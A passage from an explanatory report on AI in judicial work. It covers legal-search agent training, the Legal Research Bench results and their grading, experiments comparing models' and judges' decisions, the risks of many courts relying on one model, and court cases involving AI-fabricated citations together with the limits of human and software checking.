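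No part of this reward mentions dates. The agent learned to include them because a query with the right year was more likely to retrieve the right text and lead to a right answer. To speed this up, Fan and colleagues increased the advantage of each word by a bonus:

bonus = the smaller of 0.1 × H and |A| / 2

Here *H* is the model's uncertainty about which word to write at that point, and *A* is the attempt's ordinary advantage. If *A* is 1 and *H* is 2, the advantage rises to 1.2. If *A* is −1, it becomes −0.8, so the training discourages that word less. Because the bonus is capped at half the size of *A*, it can't make a negative advantage positive. Fan and colleagues reasoned that whether to add a date is one of these uncertain choices, and that the bonus would help the model learn from it.

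#### The results

The number of dated queries rose from about 100 to more than 250 per training step. The agent wrote 502 dated queries on the test questions for its seven training tasks and 537 on six professional exams it had not trained on. The other search agents, which Fan and colleagues trained on the same legal data, wrote between 97 and 227. Some of this gap may come from the tools, since at least two of the other agents could search only the web.

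Fan and colleagues report a gain in temporal consistency of 57.7% to 80.3% but do not explain how they calculated it. The recitation scores, which measure overlap with the official text, are clearer. LegalSearch-R1 scored 96.73 out of 100, compared with 36.39 for its base model. The next-best score was 63.30, from DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model without tools. The recitation task is close to a pure lookup test, because the index supplies the full text once the agent has asked for the right article and year.

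On the other six tasks, which include predicting charges and analysing cases, LegalSearch-R1 averaged 49.1, up from 33.5 for its starting model. Without any tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 48.4 and LegalΔ, the legal model trained on information gain, averaged 48.1. The training and the tools therefore brought a small model up to the level of a much larger one, which matters to a court that wants to run a model on its own computers. But LegalSearch-R1 had only a slight lead over the best other models on these tasks, which require more than finding the text.

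One test question shows how the agent used the index. A couple made three conflicting wills: a handwritten one in 2001, a notarised one in 2002 and an audio recording in 2004, the year they both died. Under the Inheritance Law then in force, an audio recording could not override a notarised will, but under the Civil Code, which replaced that law in 2021, the latest will prevails. The agent learned of the change from a web search, queried the index with the year 2004, and correctly chose the notarised will. Other systems applied the Civil Code and chose the recording.

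According to Fan and colleagues, the date filter removed the Civil Code from the results, but the search record they print includes a Civil Code provision, marked as effective from 2021, next to the old law. The agent still had to choose between them, and the dates beside the text probably helped. A developer should therefore keep those dates in what the model sees, in case the filter fails.

LegalSearch-R1's instructions also forbid it to use any information that did not come from a tool. When a tool result conflicts with the model's memory, the model must therefore follow the tool, which makes sense for statutes with verified dates but less sense for web pages. The index contains no judgments. Chinese law relies mainly on statutes, but a similar index for England would miss changes made by courts, such as the departure from *Walkley*.

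### Legal Research Bench

Legal research involves much more than reciting the right article, and Vals AI built Legal Research Bench to test all of it on questions about American law. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed 413 questions, spending about four hours on each. They based the questions on invented facts so that a model could not have memorised the answers. For each question, they also wrote a reference answer, a list of sources and a set of pass-or-fail criteria. Where the law might change, the question includes an as-of date for the answer.

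Each model gets up to three hours per question and five tools, which let it search the web, search American court opinions and fetch their text, read other web pages, find passages in documents it has already collected, and submit its answer. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion and every web address it cites is valid and leads to the authority claimed.

In one published question, a Virginia haulage company leased two refrigerated trailers from a finance company. Both trailers broke down, and the manufacturer went bankrupt before it could honour its warranty. The question is whether the haulage company can stop paying rent and whether the finance company is responsible for the defects. The answer to both is no, because Virginia law treats this arrangement as a finance lease, under which the lessee must keep paying even if the goods are defective.

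Three models failed this question in different ways. Claude Opus 4.8 made 38 tool calls and cited eight genuine authorities, but missed one of the 12 criteria. Kimi K2.6 made 174 calls and met every criterion, but cited no authority. Grok 4.3 never used the case-law tool and earned 76% of the points. The five models that got full marks made 37 to 45 calls.

Across all 413 questions, 13 models produced the following range of results:

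| Model | Fully correct, with tools | Fully correct, without tools | Share of points, with tools | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 8.7% | 85.4% | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 6.8% | 83.4% | 66.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.6% | 3.1% | 76.8% | 43.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 2.9% | 75.3% | 112.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 2.2% | 68.0% | 94.4 |

The weakest model with tools beat the strongest model without them. Under the calling rule, a model should always search when answering research questions like these, because *t* was well above *p* for every model.

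Scores have risen since. Gemini 4 Carbon led Vals AI's leaderboard of 5 November 2026 with 55.77%. The leaderboard uses only 208 private test questions, whereas the 42.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 covers all 413, but this makes little difference because Claude Opus 4.8 scores 43.75% on the smaller set. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead means little, since it answered 116 questions correctly, one more than each of the next three models.

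### How 85% of the points becomes 43% of the answers

Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available points but answered only half that share of questions fully correctly. A typical question has nine criteria. If a model had an independent 0.854 probability of meeting each one, it would meet all nine in 0.854⁹ = 24% of its answers. The actual rate is higher because a model that overlooks an issue tends to miss several criteria on the same question. Some questions also have few criteria, and the average pass rate across all 13 models fell from 41.8% on questions with six or fewer to 15.2% on questions with 13 or more.

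The two figures for Claude Opus 4.8 also show how good its failed answers looked. If 42.9% of answers earned full marks, the average score *x* of the other 57.1% follows from

0.429 + 0.571x = 0.854

which gives *x* = 0.74. (This ignores the few answers that failed only because of a bad citation.)

An answer with three quarters of the points can still be wrong about the main issue. Each criterion is worth one, two or three points, and at least one three-point criterion covers the central conclusion. Suppose a question has one criterion worth three points, three worth two and five worth one, for a total of 14. An answer that misses only the conclusion earns 11 points, or 79%. The models missed at least one three-point criterion on 29.5% of questions, which accounts for about 41% of all failures.

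A judge should therefore pay more attention to the all-pass rate than to the share of points. The all-pass rate is strict, since even a sound answer fails if it omits one minor statute, but the attorneys included only criteria they considered necessary to a correct answer.

### How far to trust the grading

GPT-5.4 graded every answer. To test its grading, Vals AI had three attorneys mark 341 criteria across 45 answers. The model agreed with the majority of the attorneys on 87.4% of the criteria. Vals AI compares this with an agreement rate of 83.4% among the attorneys and concludes that the model exceeds the human baseline.

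That comparison makes the model look better than it should. Vals AI describes the 83.4% in one place as agreement with the majority and in another as agreement between pairs of attorneys. If it refers to pairs, the three attorneys must have split two to one on about a quarter of the criteria, because only one of the three pairs agrees in a split. Each attorney would then have sided with the majority about 92% of the time. The 92% figure is somewhat inflated because each attorney's own vote counts towards the majority.

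The verdict on whole answers is a closer comparison. GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys' majority on 86.7% of them, and the corresponding figure for the attorneys was 87.9%. GPT-5.4 is therefore about as consistent as an attorney, which is enough to rank models that are far apart but not models that differ by one question in 208.

### Searching more, and reconciling what the search finds

More tool calls did not predict success across the 13 models. Kimi K2.6 made almost four times as many calls as Claude Opus 4.8 and was fully correct about a third as often. Most of Kimi K2.6's calls were web searches, while Claude Opus 4.8 divided its searches about equally between the web and case law. The stronger models also spent more of their effort reading and verifying what they found.

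This comparison doesn't show that a given model would do as well with fewer searches, because the models differ in much besides how often they search. The newer models on the leaderboard don't show this either. Muse Spark 1.3 Max and Claude Fable 5.1 have the same score, but Muse Spark took about five minutes and cost $0.59 per question, while Claude Fable 5.1 took nearly an hour and cost $23.06. A court can't judge an answer's quality by how long the system worked on it.

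The hardest questions required models to reconcile several authorities. The 13 models were fully correct on 20.4% of these questions and 29.9% of the rest, and every model did worse on these questions than on the others. Stricter grading does not explain the gap, because these questions had slightly fewer criteria. Questions about whether courts agree with one another had the lowest rate, 17.9%, while questions about resolving conflicting precedents had a rate of 25.6%, close to the overall average of 27.2%. Both groups are small, with 27 and 25 questions respectively.

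Models did about as well as usual, at 28.7%, on questions about whether a rule was still good law. This seems to contradict the poor results on outdated statutes in China and Thailand. The results may differ because Legal Research Bench gives the relevant date in the question and lets models search the live web, where current law is easy to find. The Chinese recitation task often requires the wording of a superseded statute, which a web search tends to return in fragments, mixed with commentary.

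### Work from a client's file

*Paper Trail* (2026) describes each task in Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark as an instruction and a client's documents, from which the agent must produce work for a senior lawyer to review. The agent has to find what matters in a fixed set of documents, whereas in Legal Research Bench it has to find the law. Both benchmarks require an answer to meet every criterion.

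GLM Legal's all-pass rate on Harvey's benchmark is less than half its rate on Legal Research Bench. This gap suggests that a court should test a system separately on working from a file and on research, since clerks need different things from it when they summarise a 900-page record than when they look up a time limit. The gap doesn't show that working from a file is harder, because the two benchmarks use different tools and criteria.

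Legal Research Bench includes only questions whose answers were objective enough for the attorneys who wrote it to agree on. That would include the time limit for the sexual abuse claim but not whether it is "equitable" to let the beating claim proceed, which no tool or query will answer.

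## Interpretation and discretion: questions that no source settles

Section 33 lets the judge decide whether the beating claim may proceed, so that question is open. Others are open because a word is unclear or two authorities conflict. A language model will answer all of these questions if asked, often as fluently as it gives a date.

### Unclear words, conflicting rules and discretion

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a family car, but it is much less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. General words in rules have a core of clear cases and an edge where competent speakers disagree about whether they apply, a feature Hart called open texture.

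Careful drafting reduces the number of unclear cases but can't eliminate them. Caputo quotes Hart's two reasons, "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim". Suppose the people who wrote the park rule had never seen a toy car with a motor. They would never have decided whether children's fun matters more than quiet, so a dictionary definition can't settle whether the rule covers the toy car.

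Conflicting rules can leave a question open even when every word is clear. Suppose another bylaw lets people use powered wheelchairs wherever the public may walk. Lawyers usually prefer the rule from the higher authority, the later rule or the more specific rule. But if the same council passed both bylaws on the same day, and one is more specific about the place while the other is more specific about the machine, none of these preferences settles the matter.

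Discretion exists where the law deliberately leaves a choice to the judge. For example, a statute may set the maximum sentence for burglary but not the exact sentence in a particular case, which the judge has to choose within any guidelines that apply.

These differences affect what a developer can use as training data. Once a court with enough authority rules on an unclear word or a conflict, later courts have an answer. *KHX* settled the question for claims that combine sexual abuse and beating, unless a higher court disagrees. A decision under section 33 is only an example, because another judge may weigh similar facts differently without making a mistake.

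### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026; first results released January 2025) tested a model on an appeal that US federal judges had already decided in an experiment. The case closely follows the prosecution of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief who supplied Bosnian Serb forces. The main question is whether someone who aids war crimes is guilty only if the help was "specifically directed" at those crimes. The appeals chamber of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had said yes in a real 2004 decision and no in a real 2014 decision.

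Each participant received only one of the two precedents, along with the briefs, the agreed facts, the statute and the trial judgment. The defendant was either Horvat, who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Participants then decided whether to affirm the conviction. The precedents were persuasive, not binding, so participants could lawfully depart from them.

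Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, designed the experiment and ran it with 31 judges. They later repeated it with 91 students. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. The trial judgment and precedent were too long for the model, so it first summarised them. These are the shares that affirmed the conviction, worked out from the differences Posner and Saran report:

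| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Acquittal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Acquittal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges treated the two defendants differently, but the precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions. Law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more. Each percentage for the judges is based on only about eight people, but Spamann's *Judges in the Lab* (2021) also found no effect of precedent among 299 judges from seven countries.

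GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern. The precedent had a significant effect on its decisions, but sympathy did not. Posner and Saran call this formalism, meaning that a judge follows legal rules and ignores everything else. The label does not fully fit GPT-4o, which still upheld about three quarters of the convictions when the precedent supported acquittal. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards affirming, perhaps because most real appeals fail.

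They also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They told it that real judges respond to sympathy, but sympathy still had no effect on its decisions. They asked it how five fictional judges with different philosophies would decide Horvat's case, and it predicted that two would reverse the conviction. But when they told it to adopt each philosophy itself, it affirmed every time. When told to decide as a legal realist, who considers justice and consequences as well as rules, it praised the practical benefits of the rule it was already applying. A realist could reasonably affirm too, but because GPT-4o affirmed under every philosophy, the instructions seem to have changed its reasons but not its decision.

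### Newer models

Posner and Saran reran the appeal in 14 further configurations, most of them with newer models. In 12, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges', though not necessarily close. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, differed from the students by about 33 percentage points on average and from the judges by about 60. GPT-4.1 responded to the precedent in the wrong direction at one temperature (the setting that controls how random the word choice is) and in the right direction at another, and a court would not want the weight of a precedent to depend on that setting.

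The same researchers then tried a more ordinary dispute. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, used an experiment in which 61 federal judges had decided which state's law governed a car accident. The injured passenger's pain, disfigurement and similar losses came to $750,000. Kansas law, as the materials described it, capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap. (The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, after the judges took part, so the experiment tests whether a model applies the materials it is given and not whether it finds current law.)

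In half the versions the court sat in Wyoming, whose rule is to apply the law of the place of the accident. In the others it sat in South Dakota, where judges follow a looser standard and choose whichever state's law has "the most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experiment's designers took that to be the state where both people lived.

GPT-5 chose the expected law in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. The judges chose the expected law 52% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always chose the law of the state where both people lived, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case.

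The judges' departures from the Wyoming rule are hard to defend as interpretation. Only a third of the judges applied the rule when it required the cap and the passenger was the more sympathetic party. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges confused the facts and others thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation.

GPT-5's perfect score under the South Dakota standard is less impressive than it looks because the standard may leave the answer open. According to the commentary on that standard, the shared home state is "likely" to have the most significant relationship, but other contacts, such as the place of injury, also count. Posner and Saran therefore doubt that a judge who chose the other state was necessarily wrong. If they are right, GPT-5 resolved an open question the same way 100 times out of 100. Developers can't infer from a model's consistent answers that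 the law is settled.

### Is strict rule-following good judging?

On one reading, the models followed the law and many judges did not. Remorse after a war has little to do with whether a commander's help had to be specifically directed at crimes, although it might be evidence of what he intended at the time. None of the judges in that experiment mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so if sympathy for Horvat decided an appeal, the prosecution would have had no statement of it to contest.

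Posner and Saran lean towards the other reading, in which judges' willingness to depart from a rule to avoid a bad result is a strength. They point out that GPT-4o decided like the students, and that few people would want students to replace judges. This argument is weaker than it looks, because experienced judges are surely better than students at much of the job, such as running a trial or assessing a witness, but might still be worse at ignoring a defendant's charm.

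*Horton* is a better argument for flexibility, but the House of Lords had the authority to depart from its own rule. A lower court can follow a rule while objecting to it. Cynthia Norton, chief judge of a US bankruptcy court, says in Norton and Rapoport's *Cyber-U* that if the law requires her to follow a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it". She might add a footnote urging the appeal court to reconsider. An AI system could do something similar by applying the rule, pointing out the harsh result and naming the court that could change it. Neither experiment shows whether models would do this unprompted, because the models in both were asked to choose between two outcomes.

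### Does the reading survive a change of wording?

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), an American appeals court considered whether an insurance policy that covered "landscaping" also covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom consulted a model, though its answer did not decide the case. In a concurrence, a separate opinion agreeing with the result, he asked, in Kieffaber's (2026) summary, why judges can't use ChatGPT to find the ordinary meaning of words. A model's training text contains far more uses of "landscaping" than any judge will ever read. But the method works only if the model's answer depends on how people use the word, and not on how the judge phrases the question or which model the court uses.

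Early research found that models often answer legal questions inconsistently. According to the literature review in *Silicon Formalism*, the legal scholar Jonathan Choi showed in a series of experiments that models are highly sensitive to the phrasing of a prompt and disagree substantially with one another. The review also describes a study by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme, who asked models which of two parties should win a dispute and then repeated the same question. Some models gave inconsistent answers to up to half the questions, even at a temperature of zero, which should make the output as predictable as possible.

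Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams also tested Hart's park rule by asking GPT whether objects such as bicycles and skateboards were vehicles, and Posner and Saran report that its answers matched people's reasonably well. But *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found at best a moderate correlation between models' and people's answers to legal interpretation questions. Both results can be true, because a model can agree with people about cars and trucks and still be wrong about borderline objects such as toy cars, which are the kind of case that reaches a court.

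Newer models may be more consistent. GPT-5's choices in the car accident case stayed the same when Posner and Saran told it that it was in an experiment and instructed it to consider sympathy. But that case came with full briefs and legal sources, so it is weak evidence of how consistent the model would be on a bare question about the meaning of "landscaping". A judge who wants to use a model this way should at least reword the question several times, try more than one model, and show the parties all the answers.

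Even if a model's answer were perfectly stable, the judge would still have a choice to make. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, criticise the hope that models can supply empirical evidence of meaning and so make judging less subjective. Someone still has to decide whether to ask what "landscaping" means to homeowners or to insurers, and the two questions may have different answers. Coan and Surden (2025) warn that a model's legal analysis can seem neutral and so hide such choices from the people who rely on it.

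### GPT-4 and the Italian Constitutional Court

*Legal Minds, Algorithmic Decisions* (Bignotti and Camassa, 2024) looked for a political slant in how GPT-4 resolves conflicts between constitutional principles. The study used 17 rulings of the Italian Constitutional Court from 1975 to 2023, on subjects such as assisted reproduction, same-sex parents and the end of life. In each case an applicant challenged a law, and the State often defended it. For each case, the researchers gave GPT-4 a description and asked five times for its own position.

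They then measured how far GPT-4's arguments were from everyone else's, using an embedding model that they had trained to place agreeing arguments close together and opposing ones far apart. On this scale, where zero is a perfect match, GPT-4's arguments were on average 0.20 to 0.29 from the applicants', 0.39 to 0.43 from the Court's and 0.65 to 0.69 from the State's. Even in cases where the Court rejected the challenge, GPT-4's arguments stayed closer to the applicants', at an average distance of 0.24, than to the Court's, at 0.53.

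Bignotti and Camassa conclude that GPT-4 favoured progressive readings of the constitution and often ignored competing values, such as the protection of embryos in a case about research. It may have ignored these values partly because the prompt encouraged a single definite position. As for the progressive readings, GPT-4 may have been siding with whoever framed the question. The applicants, who were challenging the law, usually took the progressive side, and even the shortened case descriptions included the constitutional question as they had raised it. Testing conservative challenges to progressive laws would show whether GPT-4 favours progressive readings or the party that frames the question.

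The result is weak evidence about the models courts use now. The method is still useful, because a court could run it on its own past cases before buying a system.

### Training without a right answer

Legal theorists dispute the claim that questions no source settles have no right answers. Capps (2025), for example, casts doubt on the idea that the law ever runs out. The dispute bears on alignment because, if training needs right answers and these questions have none, it might be impossible to align a model on them. But the possibility that right answers exist doesn't help developers much, because they can't use an answer as a training label if judges can't agree on it.

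A question can have many wrong answers without having a single right one. Under section 33, a draft is defective if it ignores the reasons for the delay or invents a lost document, whether it allows the claim or refuses it. Developers can train a model to avoid both faults, but the law gives them no basis for labelling one of two careful drafts with opposite results as the right one.

One response is to reward the quality of a draft's reasons and not score its outcome. Graders could use a rubric to check whether the draft addresses each factor, cites the record accurately and answers the strongest argument on the other side. But the model would also get better at justifying whatever it was going to recommend. GPT-4o could already write a realist opinion and a formalist opinion for the same result, and a judge will find a well-argued draft harder to reject than a clumsy one. Published judgments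 are also an incomplete guide to good reasons in practice, because judges leave out influences such as sympathy.

A system could instead present the best case for each side and recommend neither. This suits the claim over the beating, where the judge needs to consider both the surviving police documents and the faded memories. After *KHX*, giving equal space to the argument that the new section covers the whole claim would have been harmful, because the court had just rejected that argument. The system must therefore identify which questions are still open before it presents both sides. A two-sided answer also takes longer to read, and a model can still slant it by arguing one side better.

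The most cautious option is for the system to assemble the law and the evidence without commenting on the outcome. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner argued in a 2026 lecture that a human should "flip the coin" in close cases, so that people can argue about the decision. But leaving the choice to judges preserves inconsistencies in their decisions. Judges who received the precedent supporting conviction upheld Horvat's conviction 40% of the time and Vuković's every time. This option also saves judges less time, and saving time is often why a court bought the system.

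For discretionary decisions, a court should probably accept that drawback and use the other two methods to improve the material the judge sees. For unclear words and conflicting rules, a recommendation is easier to justify, because the parties can challenge it as a proposition of law and a higher court can settle the question for everyone.

### When many courts use one model

When many judges follow the same model's recommendation, they also risk all making the same error, and no single court can see this risk. If 100 judges face the same new question of law and each has an independent 20% chance of getting it wrong, about 20 will be wrong, and the number will almost always be between 10 and 30. If all 100 instead follow one model that has a 20% chance of being wrong and always gives the same answer, the expected number of errors is still 20, but the actual number will be either 0 or 100.

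The uniform error is worse than the average suggests, because disagreement between courts shows lawyers and appeal judges where the law is unclear. For example, if the two county court judges who disagreed about the Motor Insurers' Bureau's argument in *Horton* had both adopted the same draft, the parties would have had less reason to think the point worth appealing.

Appeals would also catch fewer errors if the appeal judges used the same model. With a panel of three judges who each have an independent 20% chance of error, the majority is wrong with probability

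3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

or about 10%. If all three follow the model, the figure goes back up to 20%. Real judges aren't fully independent, since they read the same textbooks and hear the same arguments, so the true loss would be smaller.

Precedent also makes courts repeat errors, as *Walkley* did. But a higher court creates a precedent openly, after hearing argument, whereas a model's reading can become the general practice before any court has ruled on it. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that consistency helps in technical tasks but does harm where a decision depends on values. Their evidence comes largely from surveys, so it is a better guide to which uses people accept than to which decisions are sound.

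Buying different models for different courts would help only if the models made different mistakes, and models trained on much the same text may make the same ones. Using different models would also make a claimant's chances depend partly on the local court's supplier. A cheaper safeguard is to have judges decide a random sample of cases before they see any model's output, then compare their decisions with the model's. If the judges split on a question that the model always answers the same way, that question needs argument.

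## Human checking of AI output in court

Courts and law firms often answer worries about AI errors by promising that a person will check the output before anyone relies on it. This check catches an error only if the reviewer looks at the output, has time to check it, can detect the error and is willing to overrule the system.

### From one brief to more than 2,000 decisions

In 2023, two New York lawyers had to defend their client's injury claim against the airline Avianca. Their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT. Their submission cited at least six decisions that no court had issued, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and filed what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin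 Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had defended the fake cases instead of correcting the record.

The lawyers got the text of the opinions from the same program that had invented the cases. This resembled checking, but they hadn't compared the program's output with any other source.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about fake legal content generated by AI. It held 129 cases around May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 1,455 a year later. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that it had passed 2,000 by mid-November 2026, so Charlotin had added about 90 cases a month since May. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

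A British collection shows a similar pattern. The barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three UK cases involving suspected AI hallucinations or fake citations in February 2025 and had 100 by October 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64 of them to people without lawyers and 18 to lawyers, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Lee includes suspected and disputed cases, so not all 100 are proven AI errors.

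Neither collection can show how often using AI leads to a mistake, because nobody knows how many documents prepared with AI people have filed. Two thousand bad documents would be one in a thousand if people had filed two million, but one in ten thousand if they had filed 20 million. The growth could come from wider use, from judges looking harder, or from both. The figures also can't show that people without lawyers are more careless, because they may use AI more.

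The collections also leave out errors that nobody noticed. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. If the other side spots a fake case and the lawyer quietly withdraws it, there may be no decision to include. An invented case is much easier to prove than a misleading account of a real one, so the database probably underrepresents subtler errors.

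### Eight months of readers

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the main public prosecutor in England and Wales, also acts for foreign courts in extradition cases. On 3 June 2025 it prepared a document opposing two appeals against extradition to Romania. The document relied on *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*, neither of which exists. Mr Justice Sweeting (2026) described the events that followed in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*.

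Nine days later, junior counsel for the prosecution repeated both citations in another document. In September a High Court judge considered the papers and allowed the appeals to go ahead, and still nobody noticed the error. The appellants' lawyers raised it on 3 February 2026, a week before the hearing, after failing to find the cases in the usual databases. Shortly before that, junior counsel had also failed to find them and had told the CPS. The prosecution's main written argument, dated 2 February, left out the two citations without telling the court why.

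The CPS accepted that the citations had probably come from AI, and said the critical failure was that its reviewing lawyer had not checked them properly. Counsel and the judge could also have caught them, but extra reviewers add little protection if each relies on the one before. Counsel could assume that the CPS had checked its own document, and the judge could assume that both had.

In its explanation to the court in March, the CPS wrongly said that counsel had missed the problem until the other side raised it. The judge repeated the error in a draft judgment, and the CPS corrected it in June.

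The CPS also reviewed 78 other cases that the same lawyer had handled and found no similar problem. This review is more informative than another database entry because it includes files without errors. Still, one bad file in 79 is not an error rate for AI, because the judgment doesn't include the number of files that involved AI.

It is unclear whether a second incident involved AI. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that a senior Crown prosecutor cited a 2024 case, *R v J*, three times in the written record of a decision to keep prosecuting a child. That case doesn't exist either. In October 2026 she told the High Court that she had meant *R v JTB*, a House of Lords decision from 2009. The defence replied that the legal propositions she had attributed to *R v J* were not in *R v JTB*. The court called the episode "unsatisfactory" but found nothing wrong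 with the propositions themselves, so the prosecution could continue. It did not say how the citation got into the record; AI is an obvious possible cause, but people also misremember case names.

### Orders that skipped review

Judges' own staff make the same mistakes. In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders after the parties' lawyers pointed out serious errors.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion refusing to dismiss a lawsuit by investors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* lists the problems that defence lawyers found in it. The opinion attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them, and it stated that courts had denied motions to dismiss when they had granted them. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued an order temporarily blocking a state law against diversity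 programmes in public schools. The order misquoted the law, listed parties who were not in the lawsuit, and mentioned four people who did not appear in the case.

Both judges later explained themselves in letters. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without telling anyone, although the judge's office banned its use. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help write the draft. Drafts in both offices normally go through several reviews, including a check with citation software. Each judge said that staff had published an early draft by mistake before those reviews. But both judges had signed the rulings (The Washington Times, 2025), so a judge's signature is poor evidence that anyone checked the contents.

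A ban on AI can even make review harder, because an intern who breaks it has a reason to hide the AI use, and a reviewer who thinks a person wrote the draft has less reason to suspect invented quotations. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft and attaches a printed copy of every cited case. Printing the cases will expose any that are invented, but somebody has to read the printouts to catch cases that the draft misdescribes. Since both drafts were published before review, courts could also use filing software that blocks publication of an order until a named person has recorded the check.

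Neals's corrected opinion again declined to dismiss the lawsuit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. The first version still did harm, because for three weeks the court's official explanation of why the defendants had lost was based partly on things other courts never said. Wingate's order affected more people, because it stopped a state from enforcing its own law.

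Lawyers for the other side raised the error in *Mata*, in the extradition appeals and in both American orders. This is good evidence that opponents are useful checkers, although errors they miss rarely become known. This check offers little protection to people without lawyers, or to parties who never see the note that a chatbot wrote for the judge.

### Checking can cost what the tool saves

More than 60% of federal judges in a Northwestern University study used AI in their judicial work, according to The Washington Post's *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (2026). Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, uses an AI tool to turn court filings into a timeline before a hearing. He told Wu (2026), in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, that this would otherwise take his clerks 30 minutes to an hour.

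How much of the time saved goes to careful checking depends on the kind of error. Suppose the timeline has 20 entries, each linked to a page in the filings. If checking an entry takes 30 seconds, the clerk could check them all in ten minutes and still save time. But this would find only false entries. To find an event the tool left out, the clerk has to read the filings, which is most of the work the tool was supposed to save.

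A court that counts the full hour as a saving therefore assumes that nobody checks the timeline for omissions. That may be acceptable if the judge will read the filings anyway and wants the timeline only as a guide. It is riskier if the timeline replaces the reading, since a missing event may decide the case.

### Errors that look right

The High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) compares a lawyer who relies on AI research with one who relies on a trainee's work. Both must check what they are given against authoritative sources. The comparison is right about who is responsible, but a trainee's work is easier to check. Trainees can say where they found a case, and when they are unsure they will often hesitate or leave a gap, whereas a language model usually gives no such warning.

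Invented cases can look genuine. *A close reading of the “AI” fake cases judgment* (Green, 2025) examines five that a lawyer had cited in a housing case, including *R (on the application of KN) v Barnet LBC*. Green describes the names as "mundane – indeed boring". They refer to real London councils, and the citations are in the proper form. An experienced housing lawyer could read all five without suspecting anything, so a reviewer has to look them up.

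Looking up a source helps less when the source is real but the answer misreads it. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people who had the source passage and only minutes to check it accepted most of one model's wrong answers. A judge with a whole afternoon would probably do better, but many judges don't have that much time.

### What citation checkers catch

Free Law Project, an American non-profit, runs CourtListener, a free search service. Its Citation Lookup tool finds the case for a given citation, if there is one. A related service for developers checks every citation in a document against more than 18 million in CourtListener and flags those it can't match. The table below draws on Hicks's list of mistakes and adds a row on quotations.

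| Mistake | Does a citation lookup catch it? | What else would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A case that doesn't exist | Yes, if the database is complete | A search of the official reports |
| An invented quotation from a real case | No | Searching the case for those words |
| A real case that doesn't support the point | No | Reading the case |
| A case that a higher court has overturned | No | A citator |
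| A needless concession, or a strong argument left out | No | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

A lookup in a database of English cases would have exposed both false citations in the extradition appeals within minutes. A similar lookup would not have caught the reversed outcomes in the draft of Neals's opinion, because the cases were real. A search for the quoted words would have caught the false quotations but not the reversed outcomes, because a court's opinion can contain the quoted words and still reach the opposite result.

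Users can also misread the result of a lookup. Citation Lookup checks only the first citation it finds in a pasted passage, so a hurried litigant who pastes in a whole brief and gets one match may conclude that all the cases in it are real.

Free Law Project is also building a free citator, which would help people who can't afford a commercial one. More than 80 volunteer legal experts have helped make a test set of good and bad law for it. Hicks recommends a careful read to catch misdescribed cases. Software may eventually do some of that reading, but the program that Das and colleagues tested missed most contradictions between claims and their sources.

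Every court should still look up every citation, because it takes almost no effort. But a clean result can reassure the reviewer about everything else in the draft. A tired clerk could easily take "all 14 citations verified" to mean that the draft is right, when it means only that the 14 cases exist.

### Overruling the machine

A reviewer who suspects an error in AI output may still leave it in because of automation bias, which is over-reliance on a machine's suggestions. This bias can make people ignore evidence against a suggestion or stop looking for any.

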